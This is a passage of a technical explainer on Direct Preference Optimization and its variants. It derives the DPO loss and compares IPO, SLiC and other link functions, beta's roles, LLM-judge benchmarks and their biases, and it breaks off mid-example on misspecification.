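# Variants of Direct Preference Optimization: how the divergence, the loss function and the weighting of pairs shape a language model's training

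## From human comparisons to the DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where someone has judged one answer better than the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It is meant to move a model that already writes fluent text towards the kind of answer people prefer. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict human judgments, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss function that takes about four lines of code.

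The paper appeared in May 2023. According to Lambert in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, people took until about that autumn to work out the data and settings that DPO needs. Models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then prompted a lot of follow-up work, and dozens of variants now exist. Most of them keep the data and the general plan but change one part of the loss that their designers think is harmful. The derivation of the loss shows what its parts are and what each one is for.

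### Preference data, fine-tuning and the reference model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole answer $y$ after a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y\mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so $\log \pi(y\mid x)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

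A preference dataset is a list of triplets, each containing a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (for "winning" and "losing"). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses this notation, as does most of the field. One dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used holds 170,000 dialogues between a person and an assistant, each ending in two machine-written answers and a label for the one a human reader preferred. Another consists of Reddit posts with competing summaries. The labels don't indicate how much better the preferred answer is, or whether either answer is any good.

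Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training the model to imitate good answers token by token until it follows instructions reasonably well. DPO starts training from this SFT model and keeps a frozen copy as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to measure how far the policy drifts from it. Ideally, the reference model is the same model that wrote the answers in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues had no such model for the dialogue data, so they fine-tuned a base model on the preferred answers alone, which made the reference model more likely to write those answers.

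### The Bradley-Terry model

Suppose that every answer has a reward $r(x,y)$, one number for its quality. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that turns such numbers into the outcome of a comparison. The chance that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards have an even chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. The prediction depends only on this difference, so adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change it. DPO relies on this property, although it also means that no amount of comparison data can determine the absolute level of the reward.

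The model treats human judgment as more consistent than it is. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that preferences can run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) when a different quality decides each comparison. Annotators also differ from one another, and comparisons of only two answers do not contain enough information to tell the types of annotator apart.

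In RLHF, developers use this formula to train the reward model. They adjust the model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. The DPO loss has the same form but replaces $r$ with another quantity.

### The best policy for a given reward

Given a reward, the second stage of RLHF looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

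The subtracted term is the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the policy and the reference model agree, and it grows as the policy puts probability on answers that the reference model rarely produces. The forward version inverts the ratio and averages over the reference model's answers instead. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly drift from the reference model is penalized. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and because a policy trained without it can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

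This problem has an exact solution, which researchers knew well before DPO. Write the KL term out as an average, put it in the same bracket as the reward, and divide by $-\beta$, which turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{g(y)}\right], \qquad g(y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

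The denominator $g(y)$ is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. These products do not add up to one, so divide them by their sum,

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and call the result $\pi^*$. The bracket then equals $\log(\pi/\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$, and $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy. What is left to minimise is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. That divergence is zero when the two are identical and positive in every other case, so the best policy is

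$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In an invented example with three possible answers, the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1. The reweighted values are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, their sum $Z$ is about 2.15, and the best policy has probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Halving $\beta$ raises the third answer's probability to 0.66.

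For real models, $Z(x)$ is infeasible to compute because it sums over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible answers of just 20 tokens.

### The cancellation, and the loss

Rafailov and colleagues read the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

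The unwieldy $Z(x)$ is still there, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between answers. In the invented case, $\log Z$ is about 0.77. The third answer has $\log(0.34/0.1)$, about 1.23, and the first has $\log(0.28/0.6)$, about $-0.77$. The gap between those two logarithms is 2, exactly the difference in reward, and nobody needed $Z$ to find it. Substituting the expression for $r$ into the Bradley-Terry formula therefore leaves

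$$p(y_w \succ y_l\mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,h^*(y_w) - \beta\,h^*(y_l)\big),$$

where $h^*(y)$ is the logarithm of $\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$.

All that remains is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, where $\pi^*$ stood, and to choose the parameters that make the observed preferences most probable. That is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(y_w) - \beta\,h_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

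Computing the DPO loss for one pair requires four log-probabilities, one for each of the two answers under the policy and under the reference model. An answer's log-ratio, $h_\theta(y)$, is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. Its score is $\beta$ times the log-ratio, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. The margin, $m$, is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, and the loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$.

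Replacing the reward model with a ratio of probabilities loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues proved that if the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability, then every reward function equals the score of exactly one policy, up to a constant for each prompt. This result concerns the end point of training, though. Raheja and Pochhi note that in DPO the KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution, whereas RLHF includes the penalty in the reward at every step. Several variants are motivated by this gap between the optimal policy in the derivation and the one that training on a finite dataset produces.

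### What one training step does

Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, which is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The bracket raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ before it is the gradient weight, which equals the probability, under the current scores, that the rejected answer would have won. A pair that the policy ranks badly wrong, with a margin of $-3$, gets a weight of 0.95, while a pair with a margin of $+3$ gets 0.05 and hardly affects the parameters. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate when the loss lacked this weight.

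Beta acts through the same weight. At the common setting of 0.1, a margin of 3 requires a gap of 30 between the two log-ratios. At 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summaries, a gap of 6 is enough, so the weight shrinks while the policy is still near the reference model. This is why Lambert describes a large beta as keeping the policy close and a small one as leaving it free to over-optimise, meaning it keeps improving on an imperfect measure of quality after true quality has begun to fall.

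Take one pair with $\beta = 0.1$, some way into training:

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | −2 | −12 |
| Probability, compared with the reference model | about 1/7 | about 1/163,000 |
| Score | −0.2 | −1.2 |

The log-ratios differ by 10, so the margin is 1. The policy's scores imply a 73% chance that the preferred answer wins, so the loss is $-\log 0.731$, or about 0.313, and the gradient weight is about 0.269. When training began, the policy and the reference model were identical, so the margin was 0, the loss was 0.693 and the weight was 0.5. The loss on this pair has therefore fallen, which is the only kind of improvement that DPO measures.

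Yet both answers have become less likely. The rejected answer's large fall is not unusual, because over 200 tokens a log-ratio of $-12$ means that each token lost about 6% of its probability on average. The policy is also now seven times less likely to write the preferred answer, which people wanted more of. Log-ratios of $+5$ and $-5$ would have produced the same margin and the same loss, as would $+12$ and $+2$. Probabilities add up to one, so the probability these two answers lost has gone to other answers, which people did not judge in this comparison. A fall in the preferred answer's probability during training is called likelihood displacement, and it is the subject of *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024).

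### The family of losses

DPO applies a logistic function to the margin, but other functions can be used instead. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) treated the task as binary classification, deciding which of two answers is better, and noted that statisticians have developed loss functions for this over decades. They wrote the loss as the average of $f(m)$, where $m$ is the margin and $f$ is a convex function that slopes downwards at zero, so that training at least begins by widening the margin. Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) and Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), both close to DPO in age, fit this form. SLiC uses a hinge loss, which drops to zero once the margin reaches a threshold, and IPO uses a squared loss, which rises again when the margin overshoots its target.

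A somewhat wider formula takes in the other changes that designers of variants have made:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,w\cdot f(m-\gamma)\,\big], \qquad m = s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l).$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the score, $\gamma$ is a target margin and $w$ is a weight for the pair. DPO is the case where $s_\theta$ is $\beta$ times the log-ratio, $f(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$, $\gamma = 0$ and $w = 1$.

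| Part of the loss | In DPO | An example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Score function, from an answer's probability ratio to its score | Beta times the logarithm, which follows from reverse KL | Another divergence, hence another function |
| Link function, from the margin to a predicted chance of preference | Logistic | Linear, which gives a squared loss |
| Target margin | None | A fixed positive margin |
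| Reference model | Frozen SFT model | No reference model |
| Weight of each pair | Equal | Lower for doubtful labels |
| Pairwise or pointwise | Pairwise | Each answer pushed up or down by itself |

The link function determines the shape of $f$. A pointwise loss has one term that depends on the preferred answer's score and another that depends on the rejected answer's score, with no margin between the two. A method that uses such a loss can therefore train on single answers marked good or bad.

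Published formulas for the same method do not always match. IPO's usual target is a difference of $1/(2\beta)$ between the log-ratios, which is a margin of one half, and *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) uses this form. Tang and colleagues set the target at a margin of 1. The two versions agree if beta is changed by a factor of two, but using the same beta in both will train different models.

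The general form also shows how little a new link function can do. As long as the score is beta times the log-ratio, the gradient for a pair is

$$\beta\,w\,f'(m-\gamma)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big),$$

whatever $f$ may be. The two answers enter with the same coefficient and opposite signs. Changing the link function alters how hard training pushes on a pair at each margin, and at what point it stops or turns back. It leaves the balance between raising the preferred answer and lowering the rejected one exactly where it was. A variant that is meant to shift that balance has to change the score, treat the answers one at a time, or add a further term to the loss.

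Near a margin of zero, DPO's loss is approximately $0.693 - m/2 + m^2/8$, where the squared term comes from the curvature of $f$. At the worked pair's margin of 1, this gives 0.318, against the exact 0.313. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how Tang and colleagues interpret the two terms that contain $m$. The linear term acts like a reward for separating the answers. The squared term acts like a penalty on drift, because it draws the margin back towards zero, its value in the reference model. However, the squared term acts only on answers in the dataset, while the KL term in the original objective averages over answers that the policy generates. Tang and colleagues found that the two forms of regularisation generally differ.

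### Judging the trained models

Researchers compare variants by the answers the trained models give, because loss values cannot be used to determine which variant is best. Different losses are on different scales, and the worked pair shows that a model can change in an unwanted way even when its loss value is good.

Rafailov and colleagues did this in two ways. In the first experiment, they trained the small model GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They knew the true reward because a sentiment classifier supplied both the training labels and the final scores. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO gave the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It beat Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, even when PPO had access to the true reward. The second experiment used summaries of Reddit posts,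 for which the true reward is unknown, so OpenAI's model GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Human readers who compared DPO's and PPO's summaries side by side chose DPO's 58% of the time. The largest model in these experiments had 6 billion parameters.

Most later comparisons of DPO variants use a language model as the judge. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of this method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and found that GPT-4 agreed with human verdicts more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. Papers on DPO often use two benchmarks built on this method.

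AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. The model under test and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each one, and GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge. The win rate is the average probability that the judge picks the tested model's answer. Longer answers can inflate the raw win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted the baseline model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers moved from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then sets the length term to zero to estimate the win rate if both answers had been equally long. After correction, the same prompts moved the win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the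 rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), however, requests for different lengths still shifted one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%, so a lead of a few points may still reflect length.

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) filtered 200,000 prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena to select the 500 difficult prompts used in Arena-Hard. A judge, by default GPT-4 Turbo, compares each answer with an older GPT-4 model's answer on a five-point scale. It makes each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers. A Bradley-Terry model then turns the verdicts into scores. The standard version does not correct for length or layout. When Li and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct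 for more detailed answers, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5, but the gain disappeared when they applied their optional control for style.

Judges of this kind have four well-known biases, and not all of them have aged in the same way:

- **Position.** Early judges often favoured whichever answer came first, but Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost no such effect in five more recent models.
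- **Length.** Three of Soumik's five judges favoured padded answers, GPT-4o was neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter ones.
- **Formatting.** This was the largest bias in Soumik's tests: with the content held equal, four of the five judges picked the version with headings, bold type and lists 73% to 97% of the time, against 57% for human readers.
- **Self-preference.** On the Arena-Hard prompts, the comparisons in *UDA* (2025) show some models rating their own answers higher than other judges do, and some rating them lower.

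## The view that the logistic link overfits

DPO's loss on a pair, $-\log\sigma(m)$, keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows, however far apart the policy has already pushed the two answers. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argued that this makes DPO prone to overfitting, because it can fit the labels in a small dataset so closely that regularization towards the reference model stops working. They proposed IPO, whose squared loss has its minimum at a finite margin. They first posted the paper in October 2023, five months after the DPO paper.

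### When one answer always wins

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer that wins 80% of its comparisons with another has a reward 1.39 higher. At 99% the difference is 4.6, and at 100% no finite difference is large enough. The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so an infinite difference in reward makes the losing answer's probability zero, whatever the value of $\beta$.

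An answer can win 100% of its recorded comparisons even when people disagree about it. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three annotators will all pick it about half the time. With a single annotator, one answer always wins 100% of the comparisons, and this is true of every pair in the dialogue data that Rafailov and colleagues used, which has one label per pair.

The table covers a prompt with only two possible answers, each with a probability of 50% under the reference model. It shows the probability of the better answer at the exact minimum of each loss, first when that answer wins 80% of the recorded comparisons and then when it wins all of them.

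| Beta | DPO, 80% wins | DPO, 100% wins | IPO, 80% wins | IPO, 100% wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 100% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 100% | 57.4% | 62.2% |
| 10 | 53.5% | 100% | 50.7% | 51.2% |

A larger $\beta$ keeps DPO's policy closer to the reference model when the labels are mixed, as the derivation implies. If the labels are unanimous, $\beta$ has no effect on the policy DPO converges to, though it still controls how far IPO's policy moves from the reference.

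Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the scale on which DPO measures preference. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO and RLHF both maximise the average log-odds of winning, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, minus the KL penalty. On that scale, going from a 50% to a 73% chance of winning counts as much as going from 99% to 99.6%. The log-odds have no upper limit, so a near-certain preference can outweigh any penalty.

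RLHF uses the same scale, yet Azar and colleagues expect it to overfit less in practice. Its separate reward model would also need infinite rewards to fit unanimous labels, but developers regularise that model, so it underfits and produces finite rewards that the KL penalty can balance. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection.

Real training stops long before DPO would reach the infinite gap. The gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-m}$, so, other things being equal, each further unit of margin takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. Azar and colleagues accept that stopping early can curb the overfitting, but then the length of training limits the drift from the reference model, a limit that beta was supposed to set.

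### IPO's squared loss and its target

IPO starts by replacing the unbounded reward with a bounded one. Let $q(y)$ be the chance that answer $y$ beats an answer drawn at random from the source that supplied the dataset. This is a plain probability between 0 and 1. It involves no Bradley-Terry model, and it makes sense even if preferences run in a circle. Putting $q$ where $r$ stood in the RLHF objective gives a best policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{q(y)/\beta}$. Write $\Delta$ for the first answer's log-ratio minus the second's, so that the margin is $\beta\Delta$. For any two answers $y$ and $y'$, the best policy has

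$$\Delta = \frac{q(y)-q(y')}{\beta}.$$

The numerator is at most 1, so the gap between log-ratios cannot exceed $1/\beta$. One way to train towards this policy is to minimise the squared difference between the two sides of the equation.

Nobody knows $q$, however. Azar and colleagues proved that the label can take its place: using 1 if the first answer won and 0 if it lost, instead of $q(y)-q(y')$, changes the average loss only by a constant. Each recorded pair then enters twice, once in each order. With the preferred answer first, the gap is $\Delta$ and the label is 1. With the rejected answer first, the gap is $-\Delta$ and the label is 0. The average of the two squared errors is

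$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(\Delta-\tfrac1\beta\big)^2+\Delta^2\Big]=\Big(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\frac{1}{4\beta^2}.$$

The last term is constant, so what remains is a squared loss with a target of $1/(2\beta)$ for the gap between the log-ratios.

Every pair has the same target, whether the preferred answer was far better or barely better. The difference between strong and weak preferences comes from disagreement between labels. If an answer wins eight comparisons out of ten, eight labels pull $\Delta$ towards $+1/(2\beta)$ and two pull it towards $-1/(2\beta)$, so it settles at $0.3/\beta$. For a single pair, this is equivalent to a straight-line link, in which the predicted chance of preference is $0.5+m$ and reaches certainty at a margin of $0.5$.

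In the worked pair from the previous section, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log-ratios are $-2$ and $-12$. The gap is 10 and IPO's target is 5, so IPO narrows the gap, while DPO still widens it. Narrowing the gap pushes down the preferred answer's probability, because the two answers still enter the gradient with equal and opposite coefficients. If both log-ratios moved by the same amount in opposite directions to reach the target, they would end at $-4.5$ and $-9.5$. The preferred answer, already seven times less likely than under the reference model, would become 90 times less likely.

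Azar and colleagues ran very small experiments, training policies over three abstract answers for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds for each setting. Given one comparison of each pair, all consistent with a single ranking, DPO moved all the probability to the top answer at every beta they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when beta was large. When an answer never won, DPO also drove its probability to zero. Azar and colleagues consider this second failure more common in practice, since a small dataset contains many answers that appear once and lose. They didn't train a language model, where answers share parameters and training therefore can't move each pair to its own extreme independently.

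### How the tail of the loss acts as a restraint

SLiC's hinge loss, $\max(0,1-m)$, handles the same problem in another way. It comes from support vector machines, an older method of classification that looks for the widest gap between two classes. The hinge loss pushes with constant force until the margin reaches 1 and then stops. On the worked pair, whose margin is exactly 1, it would do nothing more. (The original SLiC also trains the model to imitate good answers, a term that has nothing to do with the margin.)

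Tang and colleagues listed both losses among six from the literature on classification. The last three columns give the slope of each loss with its sign reversed, which measures how strongly the loss widens the margin; a negative value means the loss narrows it. The squared loss uses their target margin of 1.

| Loss | Formula | Method | Push at $m=-3$ | Push at $m=0$ | Push at $m=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
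| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Exponential | $e^{-m}$ | None before | 20.1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^{m})^2$ | None before | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Hinge | $\max(0,1-m)$ | SLiC | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Truncated quadratic | $\max(0,1-m)^2$ | None before | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Squared | $(m-1)^2$ | IPO | 8 | 2 | −2 |

The right-hand tail of the loss determines how training treats a pair that the policy already ranks correctly. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses keep widening the margin, with a gradient that shrinks but never reaches zero. Once the margin is large enough, the hinge and truncated quadratic losses stop widening it, and the squared loss narrows it. When Tang and colleagues repeated the three-answer test, the policy moved towards a single answer under the first three losses, as it had under DPO, while the other three restrained it.

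The same beta therefore restrains the model by different amounts under different losses. Near the reference model, any smooth loss behaves like the squared loss with beta multiplied by $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$. This factor is one half for the logistic loss, so DPO at a beta of 0.2 starts out with about the same restraint as the squared loss at 0.1. The rule fails for the hinge loss, which has no curvature at zero.

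To test whether the tails affect quality, Tang and colleagues trained models to summarise text, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model's judgments as ground truth. For each loss they tried a range of betas and two learning rates, and evaluated the model every 2,000 steps up to 20,000. With every loss, the win rate rose at first as the policy moved away from its starting point, and then fell. The peaks were about equally high and came at about the same KL divergence, but the squared and truncated quadratic losses reached them at a beta of about 1, and the other losses at about 10. At large betas, the KL divergence was lowest with the squared and truncated quadratic losses, and the hinge loss was in the middle. This order matches the losses' tails better than their curvature at zero, which is the same for the exponential and squared losses.

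In a second test, the language model PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries, and again the losses performed about equally well. All of them did best with a beta between 0.1 and 1, and the choice of beta mattered more than the choice of loss. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that the logistic tail limits what DPO can achieve, at least in summarisation. It is weaker evidence that the logistic loss is as convenient as the others, because a developer who can do only one training run may still prefer a loss that stops by itself.

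### Proper losses, and DPO without Bradley-Terry

Azar and colleagues also objected that DPO depends on the Bradley-Terry model. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replied in *DPO Unchained* that it doesn't have to. Their argument relies on the idea of a proper loss, which Leonard Savage developed in 1971 for judging forecasts. A loss is proper if no forecast does better on average than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse.

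Suppose an answer wins 80% of the time. Under the logarithmic loss that DPO uses, the average loss is 0.500 for a forecast of 80%, 0.526 for 70% and 0.545 for 90%, so forecasting the true probability is best. Absolute error is not a proper loss. It averages 0.32 for a forecast of 80% but only 0.20 for a forecast of 100%, so it favors exaggerated forecasts.

DPO combines a proper loss with the Bradley-Terry model of human choice, which uses the logistic function. Zhou and colleagues allow any model in which the probability of choosing $y$ over $y'$ is $F\big(u(y)-u(y')\big)$, where $u$ is a function that scores each answer and $F$ is strictly increasing. They also require $F(z)+F(-z)\le 1$. If the sum is below 1, the remainder is the probability that the person declines to choose, a possibility that Bradley-Terry excludes.

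Their main theorem is that, for any loss that strictly falls as the margin grows and any such $F$, there is a strictly proper loss that gives exactly the same curve when applied to the probabilities from $F$. A designer can therefore pick any such curve and justify it under every choice model in the family. The theory still excludes circular preferences, because each answer has a single number $u$.

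The theorem requires the loss to fall steadily as the margin grows, but it doesn't require convexity, which would mean that the slope never gets steeper along the way. This is surprising because the older theory of proper losses leads to convex functions of the margin. A non-convex loss can push less hard on the pairs that the policy ranks most badly wrong, which may help if their labels are mistaken. Tang and colleagues had already tested a non-convex loss, the Savage loss, and it did about as well as the others. They list it as convex, but it isn't for margins below about $-0.69$.

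In their own small test, Zhou and colleagues capped the exponential loss at 10, 6 or 3, which makes it non-convex, and trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with each version. The three resulting models won 44.6%, 54.5% and 53.0% of comparisons with a model trained on the uncapped loss, averaged over two runs on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts. Non-convex losses can evidently work, but these figures don't establish that they work better.

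The reply also does not answer the overfitting argument. IPO's squared loss falls outside the theorem because it rises again once the margin passes its target, and Zhou and colleagues note that such losses have long caused trouble in ordinary classification. But every loss the theorem covers keeps falling as the margin grows, so on a pair with unanimous labels it has no finite minimum, just like DPO's loss. A proper loss makes the policy match the frequencies in the data, which is the wrong aim when a true rate of 80% appears in the data as 100%.

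### The two roles of beta

So far, beta has been a measure of restraint. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, pointed out that it also sets the size of the training steps. The slope of DPO's loss with respect to the gap between the log-ratios is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\Delta}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

The beta inside $\sigma$ determines how large a gap counts as a clear preference, and the beta in front multiplies every update, like a learning rate.

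A smaller beta is usually thought to let the policy move further from the reference model. Kruzhilov tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The first gradients were proportional to beta to within about 2% over a twentyfold range. The final KL divergence rose from 0.54 per token at a beta of 0.01 to 0.83 at 0.002, but the model hardly moved at even smaller values.

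A simple stopping rule accounts for this pattern. Suppose that training effectively ends when the slope falls below some small number $\epsilon$, which depends on noise, the learning-rate schedule and the number of steps. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)=\epsilon$ and solving for the gap gives

$$\Delta=\frac1\beta\log\Big(\frac\beta\epsilon-1\Big).$$

For $\beta\le 2\epsilon$, the slope is too small from the start, so the policy doesn't move. The gap is largest when $\beta$ is about $4.6\,\epsilon$ and shrinks as $\beta$ increases further. In these experiments the peak was near 0.003, far below the common setting of 0.1, so in the usual range a larger $\beta$ does keep the policy closer to the reference policy. The formula also qualifies the argument of Azar and colleagues. Although $\beta$ does not affect where DPO would end after unlimited training on unanimous labels, it does affect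 where a finite run stops.

DPO's loss values can't be compared across betas either. In one pair of runs, Kruzhilov doubled beta from 0.01 to 0.02 and halved the learning rate. The validation losses were almost identical, but the KL divergences differed by a factor of about three and the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by about 14 percentage points.

To remedy this, Kruzhilov divides the loss by beta and subtracts a constant, giving $\frac1\beta\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2}$. The minimum is in the same place, but the slope is now $-\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, without the factor of beta in front. With suitably rescaled learning rates, the two versions produced nearly identical models, as the algebra predicts, and Kruzhilov claims no gain in quality. The benefit is that beta and the learning rate can be tuned independently. Adam-type optimisers, which most developers use, already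 rescale the gradients, which removes much of the effect unless beta is very small.

DPO and IPO start training with gradients of different sizes, which complicates any comparison of link functions. At a beta of 0.1, the initial gradient with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.05 for DPO. For IPO it is 10 in the form $(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta})^2$, and 1 in the version that Azar and colleagues give, which has an extra factor of beta. An experimenter who uses plain gradient descent with the same learning rate for both methods is comparing step sizes as much as losses.

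### Deciding which objectives are equivalent

Some of the many published losses are bound to be the same loss in different notation. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) presents Opal, an algorithm designed to detect this mechanically. Opal describes a method as a series of operations on a margin: adding a term to each answer's score, multiplying the margin by a weight, and applying a function such as the logistic loss. It then merges the operations into a standard form, and two methods with the same form count as equivalent. If a method has no such form, for instance because the weight depends on the particular pair, Opal produces a numerical example as proof.

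Of 33 methods, 25 reduced to 14 standard forms. Ten shared DPO's form, including Self-Play Preference Optimization, whose designers derived it from game theory. IPO and SLiC each had a different form.

These verdicts are narrower than they sound, because Gaikwad defines equivalence as agreement on which answers rank higher and which decisions are best, and says that equivalent methods can have different gradients and reach different parameters. Some entries also look wrong. Opal requires the function applied to the margin to be strictly monotone, yet it lists IPO as meeting this requirement, even though IPO's squared loss falls until the margin reaches its target and then rises.

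The test also doesn't distinguish DPO with smoothed labels from plain DPO. Smoothing assumes that each label is wrong with some small probability. If that probability is 10%, the loss on a pair is lowest at a margin of 2.2 rather than at infinity. Smoothing therefore keeps the logistic function but stops the loss from pushing the margin up without limit. The test misses this difference, which is the one that concerned Azar and colleagues.

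### Faults beyond the reach of the link

A different link can stop the margin from growing without limit and restore beta's influence when labels are one-sided, but it can't control the probability of answers missing from the data. Azar and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, only two of which appear in the comparisons. Every policy with the right ratio between those two minimises the IPO loss, whatever probability it gives the third. Tang and colleagues saw a related weakness in their summarisation models. At small betas, the squared penalty, which covers only answers in the dataset, stopped tracking the KL divergence.

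Another fault is that the derivation of DPO assumes the policy can represent any distribution over answers. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers, so changing one answer's probability changes others too. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) proved that DPO then finds the reward function closest to the true one that the model can express, where closeness depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data. Statisticians call such an estimator misspecified because the model cannot express the true reward function.

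Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta=0$, where each answer has probability one third and the average reward is 1. It can raise A's probability only by lowering B's.

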